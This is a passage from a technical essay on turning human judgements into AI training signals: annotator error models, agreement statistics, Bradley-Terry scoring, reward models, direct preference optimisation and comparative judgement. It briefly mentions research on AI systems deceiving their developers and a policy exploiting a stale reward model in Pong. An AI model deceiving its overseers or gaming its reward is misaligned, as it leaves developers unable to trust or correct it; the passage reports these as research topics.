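Allowing for each judge's error rates can overturn a majority, as an example with numbers from Passonneau and Carpenter shows. Suppose 20 per cent of stories are strong. Ann calls 75 per cent of strong stories strong, but also 40 per cent of weak ones. For Bill the figures are 65 and 30 per cent, and for Carol 90 and 20. Ann and Bill vote "strong" on a new story and Carol votes "weak". The weight for "strong" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the weight for "weak" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the story is strong is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768),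 or about 11 per cent. It is low because strong stories are rare, Ann and Bill often call weak ones strong, and Carol seldom misses a strong one.

The method also handles some kinds of bad annotator. If someone says "strong" 90 per cent of the time whatever the story is like, her "strong" multiplies both weights by 0.9 and has no effect. An annotator who is too generous still supplies information, because the method estimates how much to discount her praise. Passonneau and Carpenter used it on crowdworkers' judgements of which sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 people per item. It produced confident labels for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, at less than half the cost. But how far that confidence is justified depends on how well the method's assumptions hold.

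It assumes that every item has one true answer and that each annotator's error rates are the same for easy and hard items. It also requires most annotators to do better than chance, since a group that is mostly wrong looks the same as a group that is mostly right with the labels swapped. A two-way choice requires at least three annotators, because a disagreement between two does not show which one is wrong.

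The assumption most likely to fail is that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose that two of three annotators always choose the longer story, while the third judges well. Those two always form the majority, so the program estimates that they never make mistakes and that the good judge often does. Each further round reinforces these estimates. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a similar case with three LLM judges, two of which share training data and prompts. Treating their votes as independent leads to the wrong label even when the program is given each judge's exact accuracy. *JABER* (2026) proposes tracking two explanations for agreement, that the label is correct and that the judges share a bias, and updating both as new judgements come in. Some gold items would also help in the story example, provided that the shorter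 story was the better one in some of them.

### Discrimination and inconsistency

Dawid and Skene's method needs several annotators. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that works for one. They reasoned that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones, and combined the two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio:

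ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination is the variance between the judge's average scores for different items, multiplied by the number of times she scored each one. Inconsistency is the variance between her repeated scores for the same item, averaged across items. Suppose one editor scores three stories twice and gives them 8 and 7, 5 and 5, and 2 and 3. Her discrimination is 12.5 and her inconsistency is 0.33, so her ratio is 37.5. Another editor gives the same stories 8 and 4, 5 and 6, and 3 and 6. His discrimination is 1.17 and his inconsistency is 4.33, so his ratio is 0.27. Random scoring would tend to give a ratio of about 1.

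In *Criteria for performance evaluation* (2009), Weiss, Brennan and colleagues tested the ratio on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did difficult sums in their heads, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. Participants' rankings by the ratio and by accuracy correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The golf result is impressive because the ratio was calculated only from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's location.

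Scoring people by how close they came to the group's average answer worked better still, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. However, the participants could do these tasks reasonably well, and when a group shares a mistake, its average will be misleading.

A judge can also get a high ratio without expertise. An editor who scored stories by word count alone would distinguish between them perfectly and always give the same story the same score, so her ratio would be infinite. Weiss and colleagues accept that a high ratio is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. The measure assumes that a second judgement is independent of the first, but an editor who remembers giving a story 8 last week may just repeat the score. The ratio is most useful for finding people who should not be annotating, since somebody with a ratio near 1 adds little but noise.

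### How much annotators agree about preferences

Published agreement rates for preferences vary a good deal. *TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs of model responses, compared with 60 to 75 per cent in earlier work. MT-Bench, a 2023 set of comparisons between chatbot conversations, falls within that earlier range. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that MT-Bench's experts agreed 66 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.49 across three possible answers.

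More recent figures are no higher. For *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels for each pair, and all three agreed on 39.18 per cent of pairs, against 6.25 per cent if they had guessed. That is about 57 per cent agreement between any two of them. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 for MultiPref, 0.12 for a set of preferences between generated images, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs were below 0.2. Alpha was 0.72 on a task with clearer answers, deciding what reviewers thought of restaurants.

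If these preferences were simple two-way choices with independent errors, an alpha of 0.28 would correspond to annotators who were right about 76 per cent of the time, and 0.04 to 60 per cent. But that calculation only makes sense if there is a right answer. Annotators may disagree because they are careless, because the outputs are almost equally good, or because they want different things. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cautions that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference tasks for this kind of reason. To find out which explanation applies, a developer could ask the same people to repeat their judgements. Annotators who make the same choices again but disagree with one another probably want different things.

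### Deciding whether a model can replace a person

Developers increasingly want to replace human annotators with LLM judges, and they usually justify this by reporting how often the LLM agrees with the majority of annotators. That figure is hard to interpret because individual annotators don't always agree with the majority either. Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test instead compares the LLM with individual annotators.

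At least three people and the LLM annotate the same items, usually 50 to 100. The tester sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or that person agrees better with the remaining people, counting a tie as a win for both. The LLM beats the person if its share of wins is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which is given because LLMs are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. The tester repeats the comparison for every person, correcting for the number of tests, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of the people.

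On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset that asked people to compare two models' conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority there 68 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts matched one another, but it did not beat any of the three experts.

The test requires the same people to annotate every item, which is rare in large preference datasets. Omar and colleagues, three of whom had devised the original test, removed this requirement in 2026. Their version repeatedly draws three human judgements for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a small margin. They tried 18 newer LLMs on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each LLM.

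One of those datasets, small photographs that people had sorted into categories, also had established answers. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can pick out accurate judges when people are accurate themselves, as they were on 94 per cent of the photographs. Passing may mean much less when the judgements are preferences. In simulations, an LLM that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2, which excludes most of their own preference datasets.

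Both versions reward an LLM for resembling the people it would replace, including any mistakes they share. Whether an LLM passes might also depend on which group it is compared with. Jha found that three LLM judges all agreed more often with MultiPref's crowdworkers than with its experts, by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points.

### When no outcome arrives

In some fields, the only way to get gold items is to ask more people, and no later event settles who was right. Carlsmith discusses this in an essay on whether AI systems could take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Much of that work is ordinary science. Researchers may disagree about which experiment to run or what a result means, but further experiments tend to correct them. Mathematicians can check one another's proofs. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism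 and some political debate, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. He includes parts of alignment research in this group, such as describing dangers that nobody can yet test for.

Carlsmith worries that developers cannot easily train an AI system to do work that they cannot evaluate. He thinks human judgement provides some signal about conceptual research but has a weak record, because experts in these fields disagree for so long. If their questions have right answers, the disagreement shows that many of them are wrong, but a few may still judge very well.

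It would be hard to find those few with the available statistics. Dawid and Skene's method would give high scores to philosophers who agree with many others, but members of one school of thought are likely to make the same errors. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio would be high for anyone who applied a doctrine rigidly.

Carlsmith suggests relying more on evidence about how a judgement was produced. Researchers could study how an AI system behaves on questions that people can check, then try to establish whether it behaves the same way on questions that people cannot check. This would work for human judges only if their skill carried over from the first kind of question to the second, and expertise often fails to carry over even between closely related tasks.

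Some conceptual questions become testable. Carlsmith gives the example of early ideas about how AI systems might deceive their developers, which researchers can now study by experiment. A developer could turn such cases into gold items by showing the original arguments to judges who don't know how the experiments turned out. However, the questions that have become testable may always have been easier to judge than the ones that have not.

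## How does a pairwise comparison become a training signal?

To train on the editor's judgement, a developer shows her a prompt and two stories and records which story she prefers. The record doesn't include her reasons, so it looks the same whether or not she could have explained her choice. But a policy learns from scores, so the developer has to convert her choices into scores. The usual method comes from psychology and is almost a century old.

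### Distances from changes of mind

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he assumed only that some process in the judge responds differently to different specimens. He gave it a deliberately vague name, the "discriminal process", and left its nature open because his law would hold whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

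Thurstone got his measurements from people's inconsistency. A judge who sees the same two specimens on several occasions will sometimes change her mind, so he supposed that the apparent quality of each specimen varies around a usual value. The closer two usual values are, the more often this variation reverses the judge's choice, so the share of occasions on which one specimen wins indicates the distance between them. In the simplest version of the law, a specimen that wins 80 per cent of the time is 1.19 units better, where a unit is the standard deviation of a specimen's apparent quality.

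In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that does the same job and is easier to calculate with. Each item has a score, and

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. The natural logarithm of wins divided by losses estimates the difference between the scores from the results.

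Suppose the editor prefers story A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10. A leads B by ln(8/2) = ln 4, or 1.39, and B leads C by ln(7/3), or 0.85. A should therefore lead C by 2.23 and win about 90 per cent of the time, although she has never compared the two. Thurstone's version predicts 91 per cent. In *Paired Comparisons*, a review of the method, Bradley (1982) reports that the two models give very similar results, and credits Ernst Zermelo with having proposed the 1952 formula in 1929, to rate chess players. Examiners can put pupils' essays on a scale in the same way, without marking any of them against criteria.

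### Fitting a reward model

Scores for three stories are no help with a story that the policy has not yet written. Developers therefore replace the list of scores with a neural network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a number. They often start from a language model and add a final layer that produces a single score. For each recorded choice, they calculate

loss = −ln(chance that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice)

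Suppose the reward model scores the story the editor chose at 0.5 and the one she rejected at 1.0. Bradley and Terry's formula then gives her choice a probability of 38 per cent, and the loss is 0.97. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the chosen story's score relative to the rejected story's. If the scores become 1.2 and 0.6, the probability rises to 65 per cent and the loss falls to 0.44. Minimising the total loss over all the pairs is the same as maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices.

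The editor no longer has to judge each pair ten times, because the same network scores every story and what it learns from one pair changes its scores for others. If she tends to choose stories with a certain kind of ending, the network can learn to give high scores to stories that end that way, even though she compared each pair only once and never mentioned endings.

### The backflip

In the best-known early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips without writing a program to score them. While the robot practised, a person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, or marked them as equal or impossible to compare. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the robot to earn higher scores from it,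 continuing to train both as new choices came in. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the result by watching it. Tasks with a known score, which they hid from the system, gave firmer evidence. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method did well on some but never got past the first level of Qbert.

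A backflip is only a modest test of tacit knowledge, because most people could describe one to another person. The hard part is translating that description into the positions and speeds of a robot's parts. But the method didn't use a description, so it could also work for a judge who couldn't give one.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long rallies. As a policy improves, it produces behaviour that nobody has compared, and a reward model fitted to old comparisons may score that behaviour inaccurately.

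### From robots to language models

Researchers soon applied the method to text. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback, list work from 2019 and 2020 in which people ranked summaries, and from 2022 in which they ranked answers to instructions. When training the policy, developers typically subtract a penalty from the reward model's score:

training score = reward − β × ln(policy's probability of the output / reference model's probability of it)

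The reference model is a copy of the policy from before this training, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. An output that the policy has become much more likely to write needs a higher reward to offset the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model scores accurately, and discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

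This arrangement is cumbersome, because developers must train several networks and keep generating outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result about the training score above, which is that the best possible policy gives each output the probability

policy's probability = reference model's probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

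Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible outputs for that prompt add up to 1. Nobody can practically calculate it, because there are too many possible outputs. Rearranging the equation gives

reward = β × ln(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + β × ln Z

Bradley and Terry's formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, which cancels out. Developers can then write the chance that an annotator prefers A to B entirely in terms of how likely the policy is to write each output, relative to the reference model. They can put this chance into the same loss as before and adjust the policy directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

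Suppose β is 0.1 and the editor's choices imply that A should beat B 80 per cent of the time. The odds of the policy writing A rather than B must then rise by a factor of e^(ln 4 / 0.1), or about a million. Any particular long text is extremely improbable to begin with, so this change is less drastic than it sounds. If A is a 500-word story, making each word about 3 per cent more likely would be enough.

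Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They found that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and producing dialogue. In its original form, the method uses a fixed set of comparisons, as did the training that went wrong in Pong, but developers can collect new comparisons and train again. Some developers, including NVIDIA and StepFun, still use separate reward models.

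### What the choice leaves out

The record is the same whether the editor thinks A is slightly better than B or thinks B is a disaster. Bradley and Terry's formula can measure how much better she thinks A is only if she sometimes chooses B when she repeats the comparison. If she chose A ten times out of ten, A's lead would be ln(10/0), which is infinite. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Annotators would prefer the corrected version almost every time in both cases, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large. The paper adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often an annotator's choice would change.

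They also prove that no training method can overcome this using choices alone. Two developers might make the same choice on every pair, even though one cares most about the medical prompts and the other about the creative ones. Their records would be identical, so any method would produce the same model for both, even when they would want different ones. Training does improve some examples at the expense of others. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, the overall loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. They suggest also asking annotators how much they would pay for each improvement.

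A comparison also does not record whether either output is good. Thurstone noted that the zero point of his scale was arbitrary, and the same is true of a reward model's scores. Adding 100 to the score of every story written for one prompt would leave the differences unchanged, so the comparisons would fit the new scores equally well. This does not affect the update described earlier, which subtracts the group's average score. But the policy will move towards the best of four stories even if the editor would have rejected all of them, and a developer cannot use the score alone to decide which stories are fit to publish.

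The record of a comparison also doesn't identify the feature that decided the choice. If the stories with better endings also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict the editor's choices by scoring either endings or length. A model that scores length will be wrong about a short story with a good ending. More varied pairs can separate the two features, provided that somebody suspects the problem. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) made such a feature easier to find by replacing the neural network with a tree of explicit rules. In simulated aircraft tasks, trees with about 20 end points did broadly as well as neural networks, and a person could read them. However, the rules used measurements that the researchers had already chosen, and nobody has a list of such measurements for an editor's taste.

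### When annotators differ

Developers usually pool the choices of many annotators, and a single reward model then treats their disagreements as noise. Thurstone thought that pooling was safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. In an example that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. Pork from one of the diets won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one taster and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling the results largely cancelled out the tasters' clear preferences. Pork from that diet won 8 of 20 comparisons overall, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the diets.

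Pooling can also favour an output that people like less on average. Suppose six of ten annotators rate story A 2 points above story B, while the other four rate it 8 points below. By the formula, the six will choose A about 88 per cent of the time and the four almost never. A will win about 53 per cent of all comparisons and get the higher score, although its average rating is 2 points lower than B's.

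More annotators would not correct this. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, build on a proof that one comparison per person may not reveal which output has the higher average, however many people take part, so the same people must repeat their comparisons. If we simply estimate each person's preference and average the results, halving the gap between two outputs can roughly quadruple the number of repeats required. Better methods need only a fixed number more each time the gap halves. But the calculation treats each repeat as independent, which is doubtful if people remember their answers. Real datasets also seldom have many repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early set of 240,000 votes from a public comparison website that came from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

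*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that, with enough data, the pooled scores rank outputs as the Borda count would. This voting rule ranks each candidate by how well it does on average against the others. Suppose six annotators rank three stories A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. A beats B by six votes to four, but B gets the highest score because it collects 14 pairwise wins in all, against 12 for A and 4 for C. Everybody ranked B first or second, and the review describes the rule as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That may be a sensible compromise, but a developer who fits a reward model to pooled choices adopts it, perhaps without meaning to.

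### Circular preferences

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every member is consistent. This can happen with only three annotators, if they rank the stories A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each of the group's three preferences then wins by two votes to one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that circular preferences like the careful editor's arise because different features decide different comparisons.

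The fitting procedure returns scores even for a circle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Bradley shows that when the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on how many times each item won in total. In the three-annotator circle, every story has three wins, two against one rival and one against the other. All three stories therefore get the same score, and the model predicts an even chance for each pair, although the annotators split two to one. Training a policy on those scores does not push it toward any of the three stories over the others.

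A lopsided circle gives a more misleading result. Suppose A beats B in 9 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 9 of 10, and C beats A in 6 of 10. The totals are 13 wins for A, 10 for B and 7 for C. The fitted scores put A first and C last, and predict that A will beat C about 70 per cent of the time, when it won only 40 per cent. The policy will learn to write stories like A, and no one could tell from the scores that annotators preferred C to A.

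Developers can find such failures by comparing predicted wins with actual wins, if they have enough comparisons of the same outputs. Bradley did this for many years with food and consumer products and usually found that the formula fitted well. When it didn't, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed people whenever that product was in the pair.

Another response is to drop scores. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an output, and the one that annotators would prefer wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. For the three-annotator circle, that means writing stories like A, B and C equally often. Nash learning also has a better worst-case guarantee when annotators differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment*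 (Yang, 2025) calculates how far each method can fall short of the best achievable average satisfaction. The shortfall for standard reward models and direct preference optimisation is at least about twice as large as for Nash learning, and can be unlimited under some ways of choosing pairs. These worst-case figures do not show how large the shortfall would be on a typical dataset.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

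An annotator's time is expensive, so it is hardly worth paying for answers that the reward model can already predict. If the model gives A a 99 per cent chance of beating B, the annotator's answer will provide less than a tenth of a bit of information on average. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore favours pairs with nearly equal scores, whose outcome is hardest to predict.

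But two stories may have nearly equal scores because the reward model has not learned the difference or because the editor can hardly tell them apart. In the second case, her choice is close to random. Christiano and colleagues used a rough method to distinguish these cases. They trained several reward models on different samples of the choices and asked people about pairs on which the models' predictions differed. If every model predicted an even chance, the predictions matched and the pair got low priority. In some tasks, this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

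More recent methods have done better. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several and got the best results on small budgets from a version of the Swiss tournament, a chess format that pairs players with similar records. Their version also estimated how much information each possible pairing would provide. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each output's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, and uses both to select one pair per prompt. It matched or beat earlier methods with a sixth of the data. Because annotators also differ in reliability, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends choosing the pair and the annotator together.

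### Comparing long pieces of work

Better selection reduces the number of comparisons but does not make each one quicker. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips, and beyond a certain length the time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. AI agents now produce work that takes far longer to judge. If a research report takes half an hour to read and check, comparing two takes an hour, and the 900 comparisons used to train the backflip would take more than 22 working weeks. Aiyer and Shao identify the cost of feedback as a growing constraint as models take on more specialised tasks, which few people are qualified to judge.

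A pairwise comparison also records only which report won, so it loses most of what the annotator learned in an hour of checking both. Xie and colleagues note that the quality of a long research report can depend on its coverage, its accuracy, its use of sources and the particular demands of the task. The loss of this detail helps to explain why StepFun scores research reports against a rubric.

Developers could instead ask people to compare short stretches of an agent's work. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned less per comparison from short clips, but more per frame of video. They also suspected that their method failed on Qbert partly because people found the short clips confusing. Short stretches of an agent's work may be even harder to judge, because an early mistake may not become apparent until much later.

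## Should annotators compare, score, edit or mark passages?

Instead of choosing between two stories, an annotator can score each one, rewrite its weak parts or mark the passages that bother her. She doesn't have to state a rule for any of these, but scoring requires her to keep the same scale from one day to the next, and rewriting requires writing skill.

### Comparing and scoring

Two editors who agree on which stories are better may still score them differently. If one rarely scores below 5 out of 10 and the other rarely scores above it, their average reflects their scoring habits as well as the quality of the stories. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require a scale.

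*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring and comparison with the same experts and works. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on each aspect. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in the category, choosing a winner or calling a tie.

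The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and compared it with the ranking from the same expert's scores. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. An appendix gives all 15 but measures the gap against a different reference. When the researchers converted the scores into implied choices on the same 612 pairs, comparisons did better in 12 of 15. The gain tended to be larger for more subjective aspects such as artistic conception, where experts probably rely most on tacit knowledge.

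The experts' scoring habits differed widely, even though they could look at reference paintings for each score level throughout. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent across experts.

However, the comparisons took about 108 hours of the experts' time, while the scoring took only about 7. The study doesn't show how well the experts could have done with another 100 hours of scoring. They also had only five levels for 50 paintings, so a finer scale might have closed some of the gap.

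Annotators can also agree and still be wrong, and these paintings have no known correct answers to check against. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) tested crowdworkers on students' short answers, which the researchers had marked themselves. The crowdworkers matched the researchers 73 per cent of the time when they sorted answers into categories and 86 per cent when they compared them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.66 for sorting and 0.80 for comparing.

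Scores are still useful because comparisons don't show whether either item is any good. For each category and aspect, Zhao and colleagues picked a few paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on, and used those scores to anchor the ranking from the comparisons. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores then gave results about 0.16 points apart on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. A developer could similarly have the editor compare most stories and score only a handful.

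### Reliability in school assessment

Schools already use comparisons on a large scale, under the name comparative judgement. Teachers compare pairs of pupils' work, and a program fits Bradley and Terry's formula to their choices. The largest platform, No More Marking, normally asks a school that submits 100 pieces to make 1,000 comparisons, so that each piece appears in 20.

The published reliability figures are high. One exercise with more than 55,000 pieces of writing by primary pupils in the UK reported averages between 0.85 and 0.91 across year groups. The usual measure is scale separation reliability:

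reliability = G² / (1 + G²)

Here G is the real spread in quality divided by the typical error in a piece's score. If the spread is twice the error, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Reliability describes the finished scale, so it can be high even when teachers often disagree about individual pairs.

Researchers borrowed the measure from Rasch models, which analysts use to score tests. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) reports that when researchers split groups of judges in half and compared the halves' results, the agreement was close to what the measure predicted. But the paper also passes on a warning about borrowing the measure, because the two kinds of model define their quantities differently.

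The main dispute concerns adaptive pairing, in which the program pairs pieces that seem close in quality. In 2015 Bramley published simulations in which adaptive pairing inflated the reliability figure. Alastair Pollitt, a leading advocate of comparative judgement, objected that the simulations were unrealistic. Bramley and a colleague, Vitello, then had examiners judge 150 real English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One group judged adaptively chosen pairs and another random pairs.

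*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reanalysed the results. The essays' estimated scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 with adaptive pairing, 1.77 with random pairing and 1.52 with all the judgements combined. The paper explains that when two excellent essays meet, one has to win, and the program then places the winner far above the loser, whose estimated score is already high. With only about 14 judgements per essay, many such results spread the scores too widely. The reliability formula treats this extra spread as real differences in quality, so the adaptive judgements alone produced a higher reliability figure than all the data together.

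The most widely used correction still left the adaptive standard deviation at 3.76. Another correction, which treats every essay as having won and lost a small fraction of a comparison against every other essay, reduced it to 1.91. The platform Digital Assess has made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking has stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Hamilton and Tawn regret these decisions because close pairs provide more information per judgement. AI developers who select close pairs for annotators could overstate reliability in the same way if they calculate it from the fitted scores.

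### Editing

When an annotator edits a draft, she creates a comparison between the original and a version she prefers. The two differ only in her edits, so it is easier to tell why she prefers one than it would be with two separate stories. She also isn't limited to choosing between two bad stories.

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 writers trained in creative writing edited texts of about 200 words written by three language models. Writers earned $100 for each batch of 25, which took about three hours. In a pilot, eight writers had labelled each edit in their own words, and the researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven, including cliché, purple prose and unnecessary exposition. The 18 writers then used these labels for all but 10 of 8,035 edits. Editing also led writers to notice things they might not otherwise have mentioned. One emailed to point out how often the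 models wrote that something "seemed to" happen when the plain verb would do.

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same researchers (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 pairs of drafts and edits to train and test reward models for writing. They treated every edited version as better than its draft. The writers had also scored each text from 1 to 10 before and after editing, and the best reward model was trained on both the comparisons and the scores.

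On a benchmark of 4,729 pairs from five sources, this model chose the better text 74.3 per cent of the time on average. It was right 99.8 per cent of the time on one set that paired human writing with AI writing, but only 67.3 per cent when people had written both texts. On a crowd's choices between chatbot answers it was right 51.0 per cent of the time, close to chance. A commercial detector of AI text scored 65.0 per cent on the whole benchmark, so much of the model's accuracy may come from recognising AI writing.

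A test with nine professional writers is better evidence. For each of 100 AI drafts, an editing model produced 20 revisions and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. The writers then ranked the original draft, the selected revision and a random revision that had scored at least as well as the draft. The selected revisions had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revisions and 2.26 for the drafts. Overall, the writers preferred the text with the higher score 66 per cent of the time, or 72.2 per cent when the scores were more than a point apart. An individual writer agreed with the reward model only 55 per cent of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and about 80 per cent when it was above three points. A developer can therefore use the size of the gap to judge roughly when to trust the score.

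Edits have weaknesses as training data. The only evidence that an edit improved the text may be the opinion of the person who made it. Changing phrases can't do much about a dull premise. An annotator who judges well but writes badly may also produce edits that teach the reward model to prefer worse prose.

### Marking passages

An annotator who marks a passage only has to point at it, which is how the chick sexer Heimer Carlson revealed his rule.

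*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) used this format to study "slop", a popular word, with no agreed definition, for poor AI writing. The researchers asked 19 people with backgrounds such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what they meant by it, and reduced the answers to seven labels, including relevance, density and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted and labelled the faulty passages.

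Between 64 and 80 per cent of the passages that copy-editors highlighted overlapped, depending on which two copy-editors were compared. But they hardly agreed on whether a text was slop overall, with Cohen's kappa between −0.12 and 0.11. An uneven split of verdicts does not seem to explain this, because the annotators called 36 per cent of texts slop on average, and a statistic less sensitive to such a split reached only 0.21. Agreement on the verdicts was higher when only news texts were counted. The annotators also had trouble agreeing on labels, and kappa for tone was 0.01 even after three rounds of guided discussion.

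The copy-editors therefore seem to have agreed more about where the faults were than about what to call them or whether they spoiled the text. That would suit annotators with tacit knowledge, who can point to a fault more easily than they can explain it. But the overlap figures are not corrected for chance, and people who highlight a lot of text will overlap even when they don't agree about the faults.

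Texts with more marks were more likely to be called slop, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation may arise because copy-editors look harder for faults in a text they have already called slop.

Researchers can use marks to train a model to find faults, though Shaib and colleagues had limited success with this. GPT-5, given the annotators' written guide, found less than a fifth of the text they had marked. A much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task found 30 per cent.

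### Ties and degrees of preference

Annotators can also show how strongly they prefer an output without explaining why. The simplest way is to let them call a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two extensions of Bradley and Terry's formula that reserve some probability for ties. In one of them,

chance of a tie = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where a and b are e raised to each output's score, and ν (nu) sets how common ties are. If ν is 0.5, two outputs with equal scores tie 20 per cent of the time, and a lead of 3 reduces this to about 10 per cent. A recorded tie therefore teaches the reward model to bring the two scores closer together.

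*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that training with ties helps, but its experiments included no ties from human annotators. Such ties may partly reflect the annotator's habits. Some of Zhao and colleagues' experts never called a tie, while another called one for 25.7 per cent of pairs. Experts who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Many datasets also record whether the annotator found the winner slightly or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways of using this rating. Suppose the editor calls story A "significantly better", and the reward model scores it 1 point above story B. The ordinary loss is 0.31.

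- Meta tried subtracting a margin from the lead for Llama 2, with 3 points for the strongest preferences. A's lead becomes −2 and the loss rises to 2.13, which pushes the scores much further apart.
- The developers of a dataset called HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by up to 3, which here gives 0.94. Strong preferences then count for more in training.
- Others treat the answer as a probability, such as 95 per cent for the strongest preference and 65 per cent for the weakest. The loss is then lowest when A leads by 2.94 or 0.62 respectively.

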